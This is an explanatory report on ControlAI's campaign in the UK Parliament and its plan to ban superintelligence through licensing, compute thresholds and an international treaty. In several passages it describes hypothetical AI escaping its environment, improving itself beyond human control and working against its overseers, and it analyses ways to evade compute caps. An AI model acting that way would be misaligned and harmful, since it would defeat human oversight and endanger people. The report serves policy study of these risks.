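# ControlAI's campaign in the UK Parliament and its plan to prevent superintelligence

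## ControlAI's origins and the politics it entered

ControlAI is a small non-profit campaign group, active mainly in the UK and the US, that wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence (AI) that would outperform humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Andrea Miotti founded it in 2023 and runs it as chief executive. After a year of campaigns on several AI issues, the group published *A Narrow Path*, a plan for preventing superintelligence for at least 20 years, in October 2024. The next month, its staff began briefing lawmakers individually. Most of the lawmakers who publicly support the group are British. In August 2026, the group claimed on its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, that it had the support of more than 125 British lawmakers, compared with about 30 in Canada.

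ControlAI wants more than it asks British lawmakers to support. Its goal is to prohibit anyone, anywhere, from building superintelligence, which in practice means an agreement among states. The lawmakers sign a short statement urging the government to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", meaning rules set in law and enforced by penalties, as opposed to companies' voluntary commitments. A lawmaker can want such rules without wanting a ban. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a Labour politician who supports the statement asks for both. He or she calls for an AI bill that would make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, with the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, as the regulator.

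### From Conjecture to ControlAI

Miotti came to campaigning from Conjecture, a London company that worked on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. A draft Wikipedia article, still awaiting review in April 2026, lists him as its Head of Strategy and Governance. According to Conjecture's *Our Story*, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded the company in March 2022. Leahy led it, and he and Black had earlier helped to start EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that built large language models and released them for anyone to use. Two of these, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, were the largest open models of their kind when they came out. Some of the people who now want to stop the most advanced AI first became known for making slightly earlier AI widely available, though EleutherAI's members also discussed the dangers early.

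The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes Conjecture as a for-profit research organisation and lists Patrick and John Collison, Nat Friedman, Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried among its investors. According to LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)*, its early research included new ways of reasoning about language models, the history and philosophy of alignment, and mechanistic interpretability, which means working out from a network's internal computations how it arrives at its output. From 2023 the company focused on an approach it called Cognitive Emulation, which treated a language model as an engine and aimed to build a system around it that people could audit and predict. Conjecture compared this approach to that of the Wright brothers, who learned to control a glider before they worried about the motor.

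Leahy had by then lost faith in some of the technical remedies. He argued in a talk at MIT that interpretability work would by default do more harm than good, and summarised the talk on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. He and Alfour also wrote there about pauses and moratoriums, and complained about people who would like progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as a person across the board) to stop but think it tactically wiser to ask for less. In 2024 he and Alfour, with Chris Scammell, Miotti and Adam Shimi, published *The Compendium*, a long statement of why they expected the race to AGI to end in catastrophe. Shimi had run a research incubator at Conjecture in 2022, and ControlAI's *About Us* lists him as a policy researcher.

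"Spin-off" of Conjecture describes ControlAI's people and ideas well enough, but it is unproven as a description of ownership, so "founded by a former Conjecture executive" is safer. ControlAI describes its British arm as a private company limited by guarantee. Such a company has no shares, only members who promise a small sum in case it closes, so Conjecture's investors could not have owned a stake in it. The American arm is a 501(c)(4), a tax category for non-profits that allows extensive lobbying. In the lobby register of the Bundestag, the German parliament, ControlAI gives a Washington address, declares donations as its main source of income for February to December 2025, and names Miotti as the person who represents its interests. Conjecture could still have paid for the first campaigns or been a member of the British company, which the incorporation papers and early accounts would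 show.

Leahy advised ControlAI for some time while he ran Conjecture. In March 2026 he announced in a retrospective that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI as its US Director. His profile on the group's website, *Connor Leahy*, gives his title as US Executive Director. He works in the American operation and does not head the organisation. On LessWrong, he announced in ControlAI's name the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress.

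### The campaigns of 2023 and 2024

ControlAI first campaigned around the AI Safety Summit, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The group, whose best-known voice was Leahy, wanted governments to agree to pause the development of AGI. Leahy was invited to the summit and predicted beforehand that it would fail to deal with systems more capable than humans. He was right in that governments did not agree to a pause. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced models could do catastrophic harm and promised to keep meeting, but they set no limit on what companies could build. The more lasting British initiative from that autumn was the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, which tests models that companies agree to share with it.

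ControlAI's next campaign concerned the EU's AI Act. In the last weeks of negotiation, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, should follow codes of conduct instead of legal duties. ControlAI opposed this proposal. The final act, in force since August 2024, imposes legal duties on these developers, with heavier duties for those whose models took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train. This is close to what ControlAI had asked for, but the European Parliament and many other organisations had also pushed for it, so ControlAI's influence on the result is impossible to isolate.

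At the end of 2023 the group turned to deepfakes, realistic fabricated images, recordings and videos of real people. It wanted the law to cover everyone involved in producing them, from the developers of the tools to the people who use them. In January 2024 Leahy presented this as a first step towards stopping AI from killing people. The principle connecting the two aims was that a developer is responsible for what its model makes possible. Parliament addressed part of the problem in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which made it an offence in England and Wales to create a sexually explicit deepfake of an adult without consent. The offence covers people who make or request the image, but not the developers of the tools, whose responsibility mattered most to ControlAI.

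### Superintelligence and the argument that it could end in extinction

By late 2024 ControlAI was addressing superintelligence directly, though its definition of the term has varied. Its home page defines superintelligent AI by power, as "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* (2024), Miotti defined it by ability, as AI smarter than humans across a general range of tasks, and added that it could in many cases be smarter than all humans combined. A system might surpass people at nearly every intellectual task but still depend on a company's servers and a state's electricity. It would then meet Miotti's definition but not the home page's, so a law needs to specify which one it uses. This report uses the definition by ability, except where a legal text sets its own.

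The argument that superintelligence could cause extinction starts from how little engineers understand the models they build. Miotti said in the podcast that they can predict that a model trained with more computing power will be better, but not which abilities it will have. They correct its behaviour mostly by rewarding answers they like, which he compared to training an unfamiliar animal with sweets and a stick. This shapes how the animal behaves in training but reveals little about what it will do elsewhere. Companies meanwhile want agents that act in the world on their own. In IBTimes UK's *AI Whistleblower Warns Superintelligence Could Overtake Human Control by 2027*, Leahy adds that an AI as good as the best engineers could improve itself, with each version designing a more capable successor, until it surpassed people as far as people surpass ants. Its goals, which nobody had known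 how to set reliably, would then prevail over human ones. These last steps are the most open to doubt. Nobody can guarantee control today, but that does not show that control will fail, much less that its failure would kill everyone, and there is no safe way to test either claim. Miotti said in the podcast that he believes unrestricted development would end in everyone's death, but acknowledged that some people are sceptical. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, is more cautious in Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI*. He sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, expects such a loss if companies build superintelligence without better alignment, and writes that most people "could die" as a result. He forecasts that AI research will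 be fully automated within several months to several years.

ControlAI tends to present experts as agreeing about AI risk more than they do. In its home page headline, it claims that top experts say AI poses an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". The best-known text behind such claims is a one-sentence statement of May 2023, which hundreds of researchers and the heads of the leading AI companies signed. They agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but did not estimate that the danger is equally large. The group's endorsers also do not all describe the same remedy. In an earlier version of the home page, ControlAI's *Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks for regulation that reduces the risk to an acceptable level, and objects that developers could not comply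 with it because they do not understand what they are building. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, says that nobody knows how to prevent extinction on the current path. Both positions are alarming, but a government could act on Russell's through licensing, without passing a permanent ban.

The case for legislation rests on a separate argument from the case that superintelligence is dangerous, and a sceptic about extinction could accept it. Miotti argued in the podcast that even if one company found a way to control superintelligence, its competitors could still release a version without the safeguard, and if one country required all its companies to adopt it, companies elsewhere could carry on without it. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) argues similarly that the measures the US government has tried, such as reviews before release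 and export controls, deal with dangerous products one at a time while the companies' stated aim stays lawful. According to the article, alignment research is too far behind to close the gap. On this reasoning, a campaign has to reach the people who make law.

### Parliament and the promise of binding regulation

The UK House of Commons has 650 members (MPs), each elected for one constituency. Members of the House of Lords, called peers, are mostly appointed for life. They revise bills and can delay them, but the Commons can usually overrule them. The government consists of ministers from both Houses. It controls most of the Commons' time, so a bill that ministers do not back seldom becomes law. Members without a post in the government or an opposition party's team of spokespeople are called backbenchers. They can question ministers, propose amendments, hold debates and introduce their own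 bills.

Ministers must defend government policy in public or resign, so a serving minister could hardly sign a campaign statement that presses the government to keep an overdue promise. Former ministers can sign, and ControlAI lists several among its supporters, including Viscount Camrose, a Conservative peer who was minister for AI, and the MPs Anneliese Dodds (Labour) and Sir John Whittingdale (Conservative). They have experience and contacts but cannot introduce a government bill.

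Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also have their own legislatures, which make law on matters such as health and education. ControlAI counts their members as UK lawmakers or "parliamentarians", so its total is larger than the number of MPs and peers who have signed. A law on the companies that build the most powerful models would in practice have to come from Westminster.

Sunak's government had spoken openly about the possibility of losing control of AI but preferred to leave regulation to existing bodies rather than pass a new statute. Labour went further in its manifesto for the July 2024 general election, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The promise did not mention superintelligence or prohibition, and a modest law requiring those companies to submit their models for testing could have fulfilled it. Labour won a large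 majority. In that month's King's Speech, which set out its programme, the new government said it would seek to establish suitable legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but it did not name a bill.

No frontier AI bill has been introduced since. Writing in LabourList in late 2025, more than a year after the election, the Labour author blamed competing priorities. The article opens with the one that probably mattered most, the government's conviction that AI will bring growth, better public services and medical advances. In September 2026 the government, by then led by Andy Burnham, published an update on its AI work that again listed no frontier AI bill. AISI still tests models with the companies' consent. The missed timetable was also an opportunity for ControlAI, because a Labour backbencher who signed its statement was asking the government for something the whole party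 had campaigned on.

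## The 2024 plan: limits each country would impose

Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024) announced ControlAI's plan in *A Narrow Path*, posted on 7 October on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research. The last two names are the usernames of Dave Kasten and Tolga Bilge. The plan is written for policymakers and has three phases. In Phase 0, Safety, countries pass laws and set up institutions that should stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1, Stability, adds international bodies to keep rivalry between states from undoing those laws. In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists learn how to build powerful AI that stays under human control. Nearly everything a single parliament could enact is in Phase 0.

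### An assumed danger and a 20-year target

*A Narrow Path* assumes that AI could cause human extinction and asks what response would solve the problem for at least 20 years and lead to a stable world in which countries coordinate, instead of one country imposing its will on the rest. The paper reports finding no other plan that tried to deal with the whole problem. Anyone who shares its assumption will count a measure that merely improves the odds as a failure, and will accept large sacrifices for one that succeeds. But the question leaves no room to weigh the risk against slower medical research or lost growth, as someone who puts that risk at one in a hundred will want to do.

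Miotti and his co-authors expected superintelligence within three to 15 years. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Miotti traced the lower figure to a blog post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The upper figure allows for the possibility that bigger models stop bringing large gains and progress has to come from better algorithms. He did not think the exact date mattered much, because governments move so slowly that even five or ten years would be a tight deadline.

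The 20 years are a target for planners. Miotti called the number a "forcing function" because writing it down makes planners ask whether they really expect the whole set of measures to last that long. He also chose it partly because new institutions and a new science take a long time to build, and people underestimate how long. People with experience of such work tend to tell him that 20 years may be too few. He agreed with his interviewer that in principle the ban should last until researchers can understand and control such systems, and that 20 years gives people a figure to unite behind.

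ControlAI's plan is more demanding than a later proposal from people who share its worry about losing control. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen, who both co-wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, published a plan with four co-authors in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they want to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. They would use that time to develop it gradually, while ControlAI would ban its development for twice as long.

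### The four prohibitions

Phase 0 has four conditions: no AI that improves AI, no AI that can break out of its environment, no "unbounded" AI, and a limit on general intelligence that keeps AI below superhuman level. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, ControlAI's short brief for the UK, lists the same four as prohibitions for a British regulator to enforce. AISI would become that regulator, independent but under the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology. The prohibitions would apply to every model, however little computing power went into it. A version of the brief for use in any country would let the regulator withdraw a developer's licences, delete its systems and prosecute it. The full plan goes as far as dissolving a company and auctioning its assets.

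The ban on AI that improves AI is meant to prevent the runaway self-improvement that Leahy warns of. AI could not play a major role in research that makes AI better. An assistant could still correct a programmer's typos or write a trivial function, but a developer could not let a language model train itself by adjusting its own parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. The policy covers only "found systems", which a computer produces through mathematical optimisation, and not code that a person wrote. Ordinary software, such as a compiler, therefore stays legal however much it speeds up the research. But every large language model, including one used as a coding assistant, is a found system, because training adjusts its billions of parameters step by step to reduce its errors.

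To catch a breach, the regulator would have to know who or what had written the code in a developer's training programs. Inspectors could ask for the records that companies keep of every change, which would reveal a program that ran experiments overnight and altered the next model without anyone's approval. The records would be much less useful for catching a programmer who accepts a model's suggestion, edits it and saves it under her own name. AI help ranges continuously from fixing a typo to designing an experiment, and companies would naturally describe their tools as doing the former. This prohibition would interfere with their daily work more than any other, and more today than in 2024, because programming with AI has become routine. A regulator could probably enforce a narrower ban on systems that improve other systems without a person approving each step, but assistants could still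 speed up programmers' work, which is part of what worries ControlAI.

An AI breaks out of its environment when it reaches computers or networks that its operators have not assigned to it, for example by exploiting a flaw in the software around it. ControlAI's UK brief would forbid AI systems to do this. It would also forbid them to use outside systems with permission if the regulator considers the extent of that access unsafe by design. An assistant that searches the web or books train tickets would stay legal until the regulator found its access excessive, but the brief does not specify where that limit lies. The version for any country is stricter, because it requires that AI not "be able to" escape. Network logs or a complaint from the other computer's owner may reveal an escape after it has happened, but testers have to find the ability to escape beforehand, by sealing a model in and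 telling it to get out. If the model fails, they learn only that it failed with those tools and instructions.

*Bounded AI might be viable*, an essay on the same idea, treats a system as unbounded if nobody can justify an upper limit on its capabilities that would exclude catastrophe. A bounded system may still have large effects, as long as they stay within a chosen field and obey constraints there. For example, software that predicts the shape of proteins is clearly bounded because it can only produce predictions about proteins. ControlAI's legal test is whether the developer can present a safety case, which its general brief defines as robust arguments for why the AI "won't use the capabilities of concern". Without one, the developer may not build or release the system.

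A regulator could detect a missing safety case by asking for it, but judging one is harder. A developer might argue that its model cannot design a dangerous virus, or that it can but always refuses. The words "won't use" seem to allow the second argument, which is weaker because it depends on the model behaving the same way outside the laboratory as inside. If Miotti is right that a large general model's abilities are unpredictable, nobody can write a rigorous case of either kind for one. A strict regulator would then have to refuse every leading chatbot, while a lenient one would accept a record of tests and safeguards, which companies already produce voluntarily. The brief does not specify how strict the regulator should be, so the prohibition could outlaw most of the current industry or only add to its paperwork.

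The last prohibition is on superintelligence itself. AI "must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks", though it may be far better than people at chess or at reading X-rays. To detect a breach, the regulator would need a measure of general intelligence. The brief refers to "general intelligence benchmarks" without naming any, and Miotti said in the podcast that no such measure exists. He compared this to temperature before thermometers, when people could tell hot from cold but could not measure the difference. Until there is a measure of intelligence, he would use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as the best available substitute. In practice, the ban on superintelligence therefore depends on the licensing system.

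### Three licences

A developer would need a training licence before a training run of more than 10^25 operations (FLOP), the threshold given in the UK brief. The application would include a plan for reducing risks, in line with what AI companies promised at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and a procedure for shutting down a system whose risks prove unacceptable. Because the developer would have to apply before training the model, the regulator could stop a dangerous model from being built, which a law that applies only from the sale of a product could not do.

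Cloud providers and data centres that operate above 10^17 FLOP/s would need a compute licence. This threshold measures operations per second, whereas the training threshold is a total number of operations. Licence holders would have to track their hardware and, like banks, check who their customers are. Companies that build products on a licensed model would need an application licence, which would be granted automatically unless the product significantly increased the model's capabilities. In its US brief, ControlAI adds that application licences would fit American proposals to regulate AI sector by sector, because a company could not build a dangerous general-purpose model and then seek approval only for one narrow use.

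The brief proposes a new AI Security Board, with scientific advisers, that could set thresholds and order the shutdown of a model or application. It also proposes using the four prohibitions as the thresholds of unacceptable risk that governments committed in Seoul to identify.

Whether a model needs a training licence is a matter of arithmetic. For the usual kind of language model, training takes roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens takes

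6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is 63% of the threshold, so the developer needs no training licence. The figures match Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in April 2024. The formula also works for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two Chinese models that use only some groups of their parameters for each token, but it counts only the parameters in use.

| Model | Parameters in use per token | Training tokens | Approximate training compute (FLOP) | Training licence? |
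|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |

The leading American companies do not publish how much compute they use to train their best models, so outsiders can only estimate it. Estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, are around 2 × 10^25 operations, and the largest models since then have almost certainly taken more. The training licence would therefore cover the richest companies' flagship models, but not DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2, which came close to those flagships on many tests when they were released and were trained with much less compute.

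The compute licence would catch some of the training that the training licence misses. A data centre running at the threshold of 10^17 FLOP/s would need two years at full speed to train the 70-billion-parameter model, and more than three to reach 10^25 FLOP. Anyone who wanted to train faster would have to use a licensed data centre, whose operator would know who they were. But the licence would also apply to fairly small clusters. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so about 100 of them, worth a few million dollars, would need a licence. President Biden's executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports only from clusters a thousand times as fast. Isambard-AI, the public research supercomputer in Bristol, has more than 5,000 comparable chips and would be about 50 times over the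 threshold. ControlAI does not specify the type of arithmetic, and the H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so by that measure about 50 chips would need a licence.

A developer could also try to stay below 10^25 by dividing the work. It could train two models of 6.3 × 10^24 each and merge them, for a total of 1.26 × 10^25. Or it could use a large model to write the training text for a small one and count only the second run. A law could prevent both by counting all the computation that contributed to the final model, including any that produced its training data. The brief contains no such rule. Adding one would be easy, but checking compliance would be harder because the regulator would have to reconstruct a model's whole history from the developer's records.

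### What better algorithms do to a threshold

Efficiency gains are a more serious problem than evasion, because they weaken the threshold even when everyone obeys the law. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. In 2020 and 2021, developers mostly trained very large models on relatively little text. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed in 2022 that this was wasteful. Its earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, using about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Its new model, Chinchilla, had a quarter of the parameters and nearly five times the text. It used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP and performed much better. Miotti used this example on the Future of Life Institute Podcast. He also mentioned OpenAI's o1, which gives better answers because it computes for longer when someone asks a question. Training compute does not include that work. He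 concluded that compute thresholds are useful but that a policy cannot rely on them alone.

The efficiency of language model algorithms cannot keep growing at its recent rate forever. Common estimates of that rate are close to a threefold gain every year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability would fall over 20 years by a factor of 3^20, or about 3.5 billion. What takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 2.9 × 10^15, which an H100 can do in three seconds. That is enough to train a model of 100 million parameters on about five million tokens, the length of a few dozen novels, and nobody expects such a model to know law, medicine and several programming languages.

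But five years at the same rate, rather than 20, would be enough to defeat the thresholds. The factor would then be 243, and training a model with the abilities of today's 10^25 FLOP model would take 4.1 × 10^22 FLOP. A data centre just below the compute licence threshold could do this in about five days at full speed, or perhaps two weeks in practice. Neither the developer nor the data centre would need a licence, and the regulator would probably never learn of the model.

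Such a model would still not be a superintelligence. How long a fixed threshold can hold back superintelligence depends on C, the unknown amount of compute it would take to build one with today's algorithms. After t years the requirement falls to C/3^t, and the threshold stops helping once that reaches 10^25. This takes a little over six years if C is 10^28, and ten and a half if C is 10^30. For the threshold to last the full 20 years, C would have to be at least 3.5 × 10^34, which is many millions of times more compute than any developer has used for a model so far. Miotti's test for his own plan is whether one actually expects the measures to hold for 20 years. A fixed threshold of 10^25 fails that test unless superintelligence is extraordinarily far away, in which case the plan would be less urgent.

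Under ControlAI's plan, the AI Security Board could lower the threshold. In comments on a Californian report about AI regulation, LawAI, a group that researches AI and the law, writes that governments will probably need to update thresholds based on training compute, because better algorithms and chips may make them obsolete. Lowering the threshold should work well for a few years. To keep up with a threefold annual gain, the board would divide the threshold by three each year, and the 70-billion-parameter model would need a licence after about five months. After ten years, though, the threshold would be 1.7 × 10^20, which one H100 could reach in two days. Licensing would then apply to anyone with a good computer instead of a handful of companies. The board would also tend to lower the threshold too late, because companies keep their best methods secret and it could not measure improvements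 it did not know about.

The other answer is to slow the improvement in efficiency. If efficiency grew by half each year instead of tripling, it would increase about 3,300-fold over 20 years instead of 3.5 billion-fold. A fixed threshold of 10^25 would then last 20 years if C were above 3.3 × 10^28, a much less extreme figure. The speed of research therefore matters far more to the plan than the exact threshold. The 20-year target depends most on the ban on AI that improves AI, which also looks like the most burdensome part of Phase 0.

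This ban probably would not be enough. It would prevent automation from accelerating research, but people found the Chinchilla result without AI doing the research, and people made most of the gains behind the estimate of three times a year. The UK brief places no restriction on human researchers. Licensing would slow them somewhat, because they often need large experiments to test an idea. To slow them a lot, a government would have to control what they may study or publish, as the US does with nuclear weapons design. Universities and companies would resist such controls much more strongly than a licence for the largest training runs, and lawmakers who support the licence might not vote for the controls.

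The four prohibitions apply at any level of compute, so a superintelligence would be illegal however little compute it took to train. The regulator would learn about large projects from their licence applications, but projects below the thresholds wouldn't need a licence, so finding them would depend on whistleblowers, luck or visible misbehaviour by the system. Miotti answers the worry about excessive state control by pointing out that nobody may build a nuclear weapon in their backyard and that most people are glad of it. The comparison works well while advanced AI needs a building full of specialised chips, which inspectors can find as they can find a uranium enrichment plant. It becomes weaker each year as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed.

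In one country, the thresholds could plausibly delay superintelligence for several years, and for longer if progress in algorithms slows on its own. That delay is valuable if governments use the time, but it is well short of what the plan promises.

### Defining capability without banning useful AI

Many people object that "general intelligence" is too vague for a statute. A law can still work without a sharp natural boundary. As LawAI points out, most characteristics that the law regulates are continuous, and governments draw lines even though nothing changes suddenly at the chosen number. Driving at 71 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 70, but police can enforce the limit because they can measure speed. General intelligence has neither a set threshold nor a reliable measure, so two competent experts could test the same model and disagree about whether it had surpassed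 people. A court would struggle to convict a developer on that basis, especially if the penalty was prison.

One way to avoid this problem is to classify companies instead of models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank on international affairs, published a proposal to regulate AI companies by characteristics such as how much they spend on AI research or compute in a year. An auditor can check spending, and a company cannot avoid the rule by dividing its work among several smaller models. For the next few years, this would probably be a better trigger than 10^25 FLOP, because it would also cover a large developer whose models are unusually efficient. But it would not be enough to meet the 20-year target. If algorithms keep improving, a small group with a small budget will eventually be able to do what only the largest companies can do now, and neither a spending threshold nor a compute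 threshold will cover it.

ControlAI's later material moves towards wider definitions. *Designing the DIP* presents ControlAI's campaign strategy, the Direct Institutional Plan, as an application of the principles in *A Narrow Path*. According to *The Direct Institutional Plan*, the strategy begins with policies that target the development of superintelligence "and precursor technologies". A regulator could enforce a rule about precursors without proving that a system is superintelligent. If it waited for that proof, it would act too late. A rule about precursors also covers more of what companies do now. The superintelligence bill of 2026 needed its own statutory definition.

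The plan would restrict some kinds of useful AI more than others. Specialised scientific and medical systems would mostly be unaffected, since they rarely come near 10^25 FLOP and their developers can explain what they are unable to do. General chatbots would remain available if the regulator accepted test results as a safety case. The regulator would also decide whether to allow agents that act across many outside systems. Tools that help engineers build better AI would be restricted most, which ControlAI would regard as the purpose of the law.

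Licensing can also protect the companies it is supposed to restrain. An article on AI licensing in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, warns that excessively complex or overbroad rules could lock in the dominance of a few powerful firms or halt progress unnecessarily. The training licence raises this concern least, because a run of 10^25 FLOP costs something like $15 million in rented chips, and anyone who needs the licence can afford lawyers. The other two licences would apply to smaller organisations, such as a start-up that adapts a licensed model for dentists or a university with a hundred chips. Automatic approval should spare the start-up most of the trouble if it can show that it has not significantly increased the model's capabilities, which are hard to measure.

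Miotti does not deny a trade-off between speed and safety. He replied in the podcast that society would change enormously even without superintelligence, and that at current rates AI would automate the "vast majority" of labour. If so, society would lose much less from the ban than critics fear. But AI that can do most human work is close to AI that surpasses people in general tasks. The regulator would have to allow the first and prevent the second, while companies earned large sums from AI right up to the limit and there was no agreed way to measure how near they were.

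## The 2024 plan: international enforcement and what follows the ban

A country that adopted every measure in Phase 0 could still fall victim to a superintelligence built in another country. It would also have given up an industry that its rivals kept, and its companies and armed forces would press it to reconsider. The treaty in Phase 1 of *A Narrow Path* is meant to remove that pressure. Miotti had sketched much of the treaty, and of Phase 2, in three papers in 2023.

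### A commission that inspects and a laboratory that builds

The plan's International AI Safety Commission would do for AI roughly what the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Miotti said the commission would track stocks of computing power, check that each member runs a licensing system and enforces the Phase 0 prohibitions, and let members monitor one another. He thinks the nuclear model fits because advanced AI depends on specialised chips, which very few companies can supply. ASML in the Netherlands makes the chipmaking machines, TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make the chips, and Nvidia in the US designs most of those chips. He sees one big difference between an AI agent and a bomb, because the agent acts without anyone using it and may work against the people in charge of it.

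The plan's laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), would carry out research too risky for private companies, under the kind of security that states use for military secrets. Once GUARD had proved a result safe, it would share the result with the treaty's members. Countries that joined would therefore gain research results as well as a lower risk of extinction.

The treaty would also stop the most powerful models from spreading, including open-weight ones, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run. Critics of such limits often fear global surveillance, but Miotti replies that proliferation would bring more of it. A government can monitor a few hundred data centres without monitoring home computers, but it would have to monitor those too if people could run a dangerous model on them.

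Members would impose sanctions on a state that broke the rules or tried to evade them. Miotti did not say which sanctions, or what would happen if they failed.

### The papers of 2023

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed GUARD's predecessor, a single institution with a worldwide monopoly on developing advanced AI. Cloud providers in member countries would block everyone else's training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Members would also refuse to export AI chips, chip blueprints and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

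*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a paper for the Bletchley summit, proposed that MAGIC also enforce the compute cap and maintain a "kill switch", a procedure in which officials detect a danger, raise the alarm, and order a halt to a training run or the withdrawal of a model. They would rehearse it regularly and time how long it took. The 2024 plan divides these roles between the commission and GUARD. That is an improvement, because a laboratory that also enforced the ban would be policing its own competitors without any oversight.

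The third paper, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), is a draft treaty in 14 articles. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of such proposals, lists Akash Wasil as Miotti's co-author on both this paper and *Taking control*. The treaty would ban developing, possessing or using any AI system that took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and would regulate those above 10^21. GPT-4, on sale since March 2023, had probably taken about 20 times the upper limit, so the treaty would have outlawed the best model on the market. A single H100 chip can perform 10^21 operations in 12 days at full speed, so requirements such as risk assessments and outside audits could have applied to a student with one such chip. The draft also has a loophole, because it defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, while developers do most of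 their training in 16-bit arithmetic, which would not count towards the limits if a court read the definition literally.

Miotti's draft treaty would be easy to join and to leave. It would enter into force 60 days after a second country ratified it, so any two countries could start it. A member could withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. The wording comes almost directly from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. North Korea invoked that treaty's clause in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Members of Miotti's treaty would report where they kept large concentrations of chips, but they would promise only to negotiate in good faith on inspections by outsiders, which a suspicious government would want settled before it signed.

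### How members would check on one another

By 2024 Miotti had a more specific idea of how to verify compliance. He told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that inspectors could start by visiting large data centres in person, since these are hard to hide and use a great deal of energy. The plan would also cap the total computing power of each data centre, at a level he called "pretty high". This is meant to lengthen breakout time, an arms-control term for the time a state needs to obtain what is banned once it decides to cheat.

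He gave no figures, but the arithmetic is simple. Take a data centre limited to 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s, and a forbidden model that needs 10^27 FLOP:

breakout time = training compute ÷ computing speed = 10^27 ÷ 10^19 = 10^8 seconds,

or a little over three years at full speed. If the state smuggles in another 10,000 chips, this falls to about a year and a half. Better algorithms shorten it too. At a threefold gain each year, a model of the same ability would need a ninth of the compute after two years, and the original data centre could train it in about four months. The commission would have to keep lowering the cap and making members remove chips they had installed legally.

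A state could also spread the training over many data centres, each of them below the cap. Miotti replies that this is inefficient, because the chips have to exchange information constantly and connections between distant sites are slow. That was a good answer in 2024, but people are trying to reduce the inefficiency. Late that year, the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on chips in several countries. The training run was small, at about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, but it showed that the method works.

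In the longer term, Miotti would prefer to build verification into the chips. A chip could report how much computation a training run had used and confirm that the developer had a valid licence. Inspectors could then learn more than they can about nuclear programmes, because uranium cannot record how it is used. Only prototypes existed when he spoke, and states already own millions of chips without the feature. He argues that governments should agree on the institutions first and start with human inspectors.

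The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, proposes relying more on monitoring the training itself. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, and ban training above 10^24 FLOP, the same limit as in Miotti's 2023 treaty. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers would also have to report runs between a lower threshold and this limit, including their code and data. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve such a run, and the treaty's technical body could examine the model at checkpoints and pause the training.

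ControlAI's cap works even without inspectors on site, because a data centre that is too slow cannot train a forbidden model quickly. But under the cap alone, the commission would not know what a legal data centre is computing. MIRI's inspectors would know, and could stop a run that produced alarming results, but this would mean admitting a rival's officials to every important AI project. MIRI tries to limit the risk of theft by having staff read the data under supervision at the developer's secure site.

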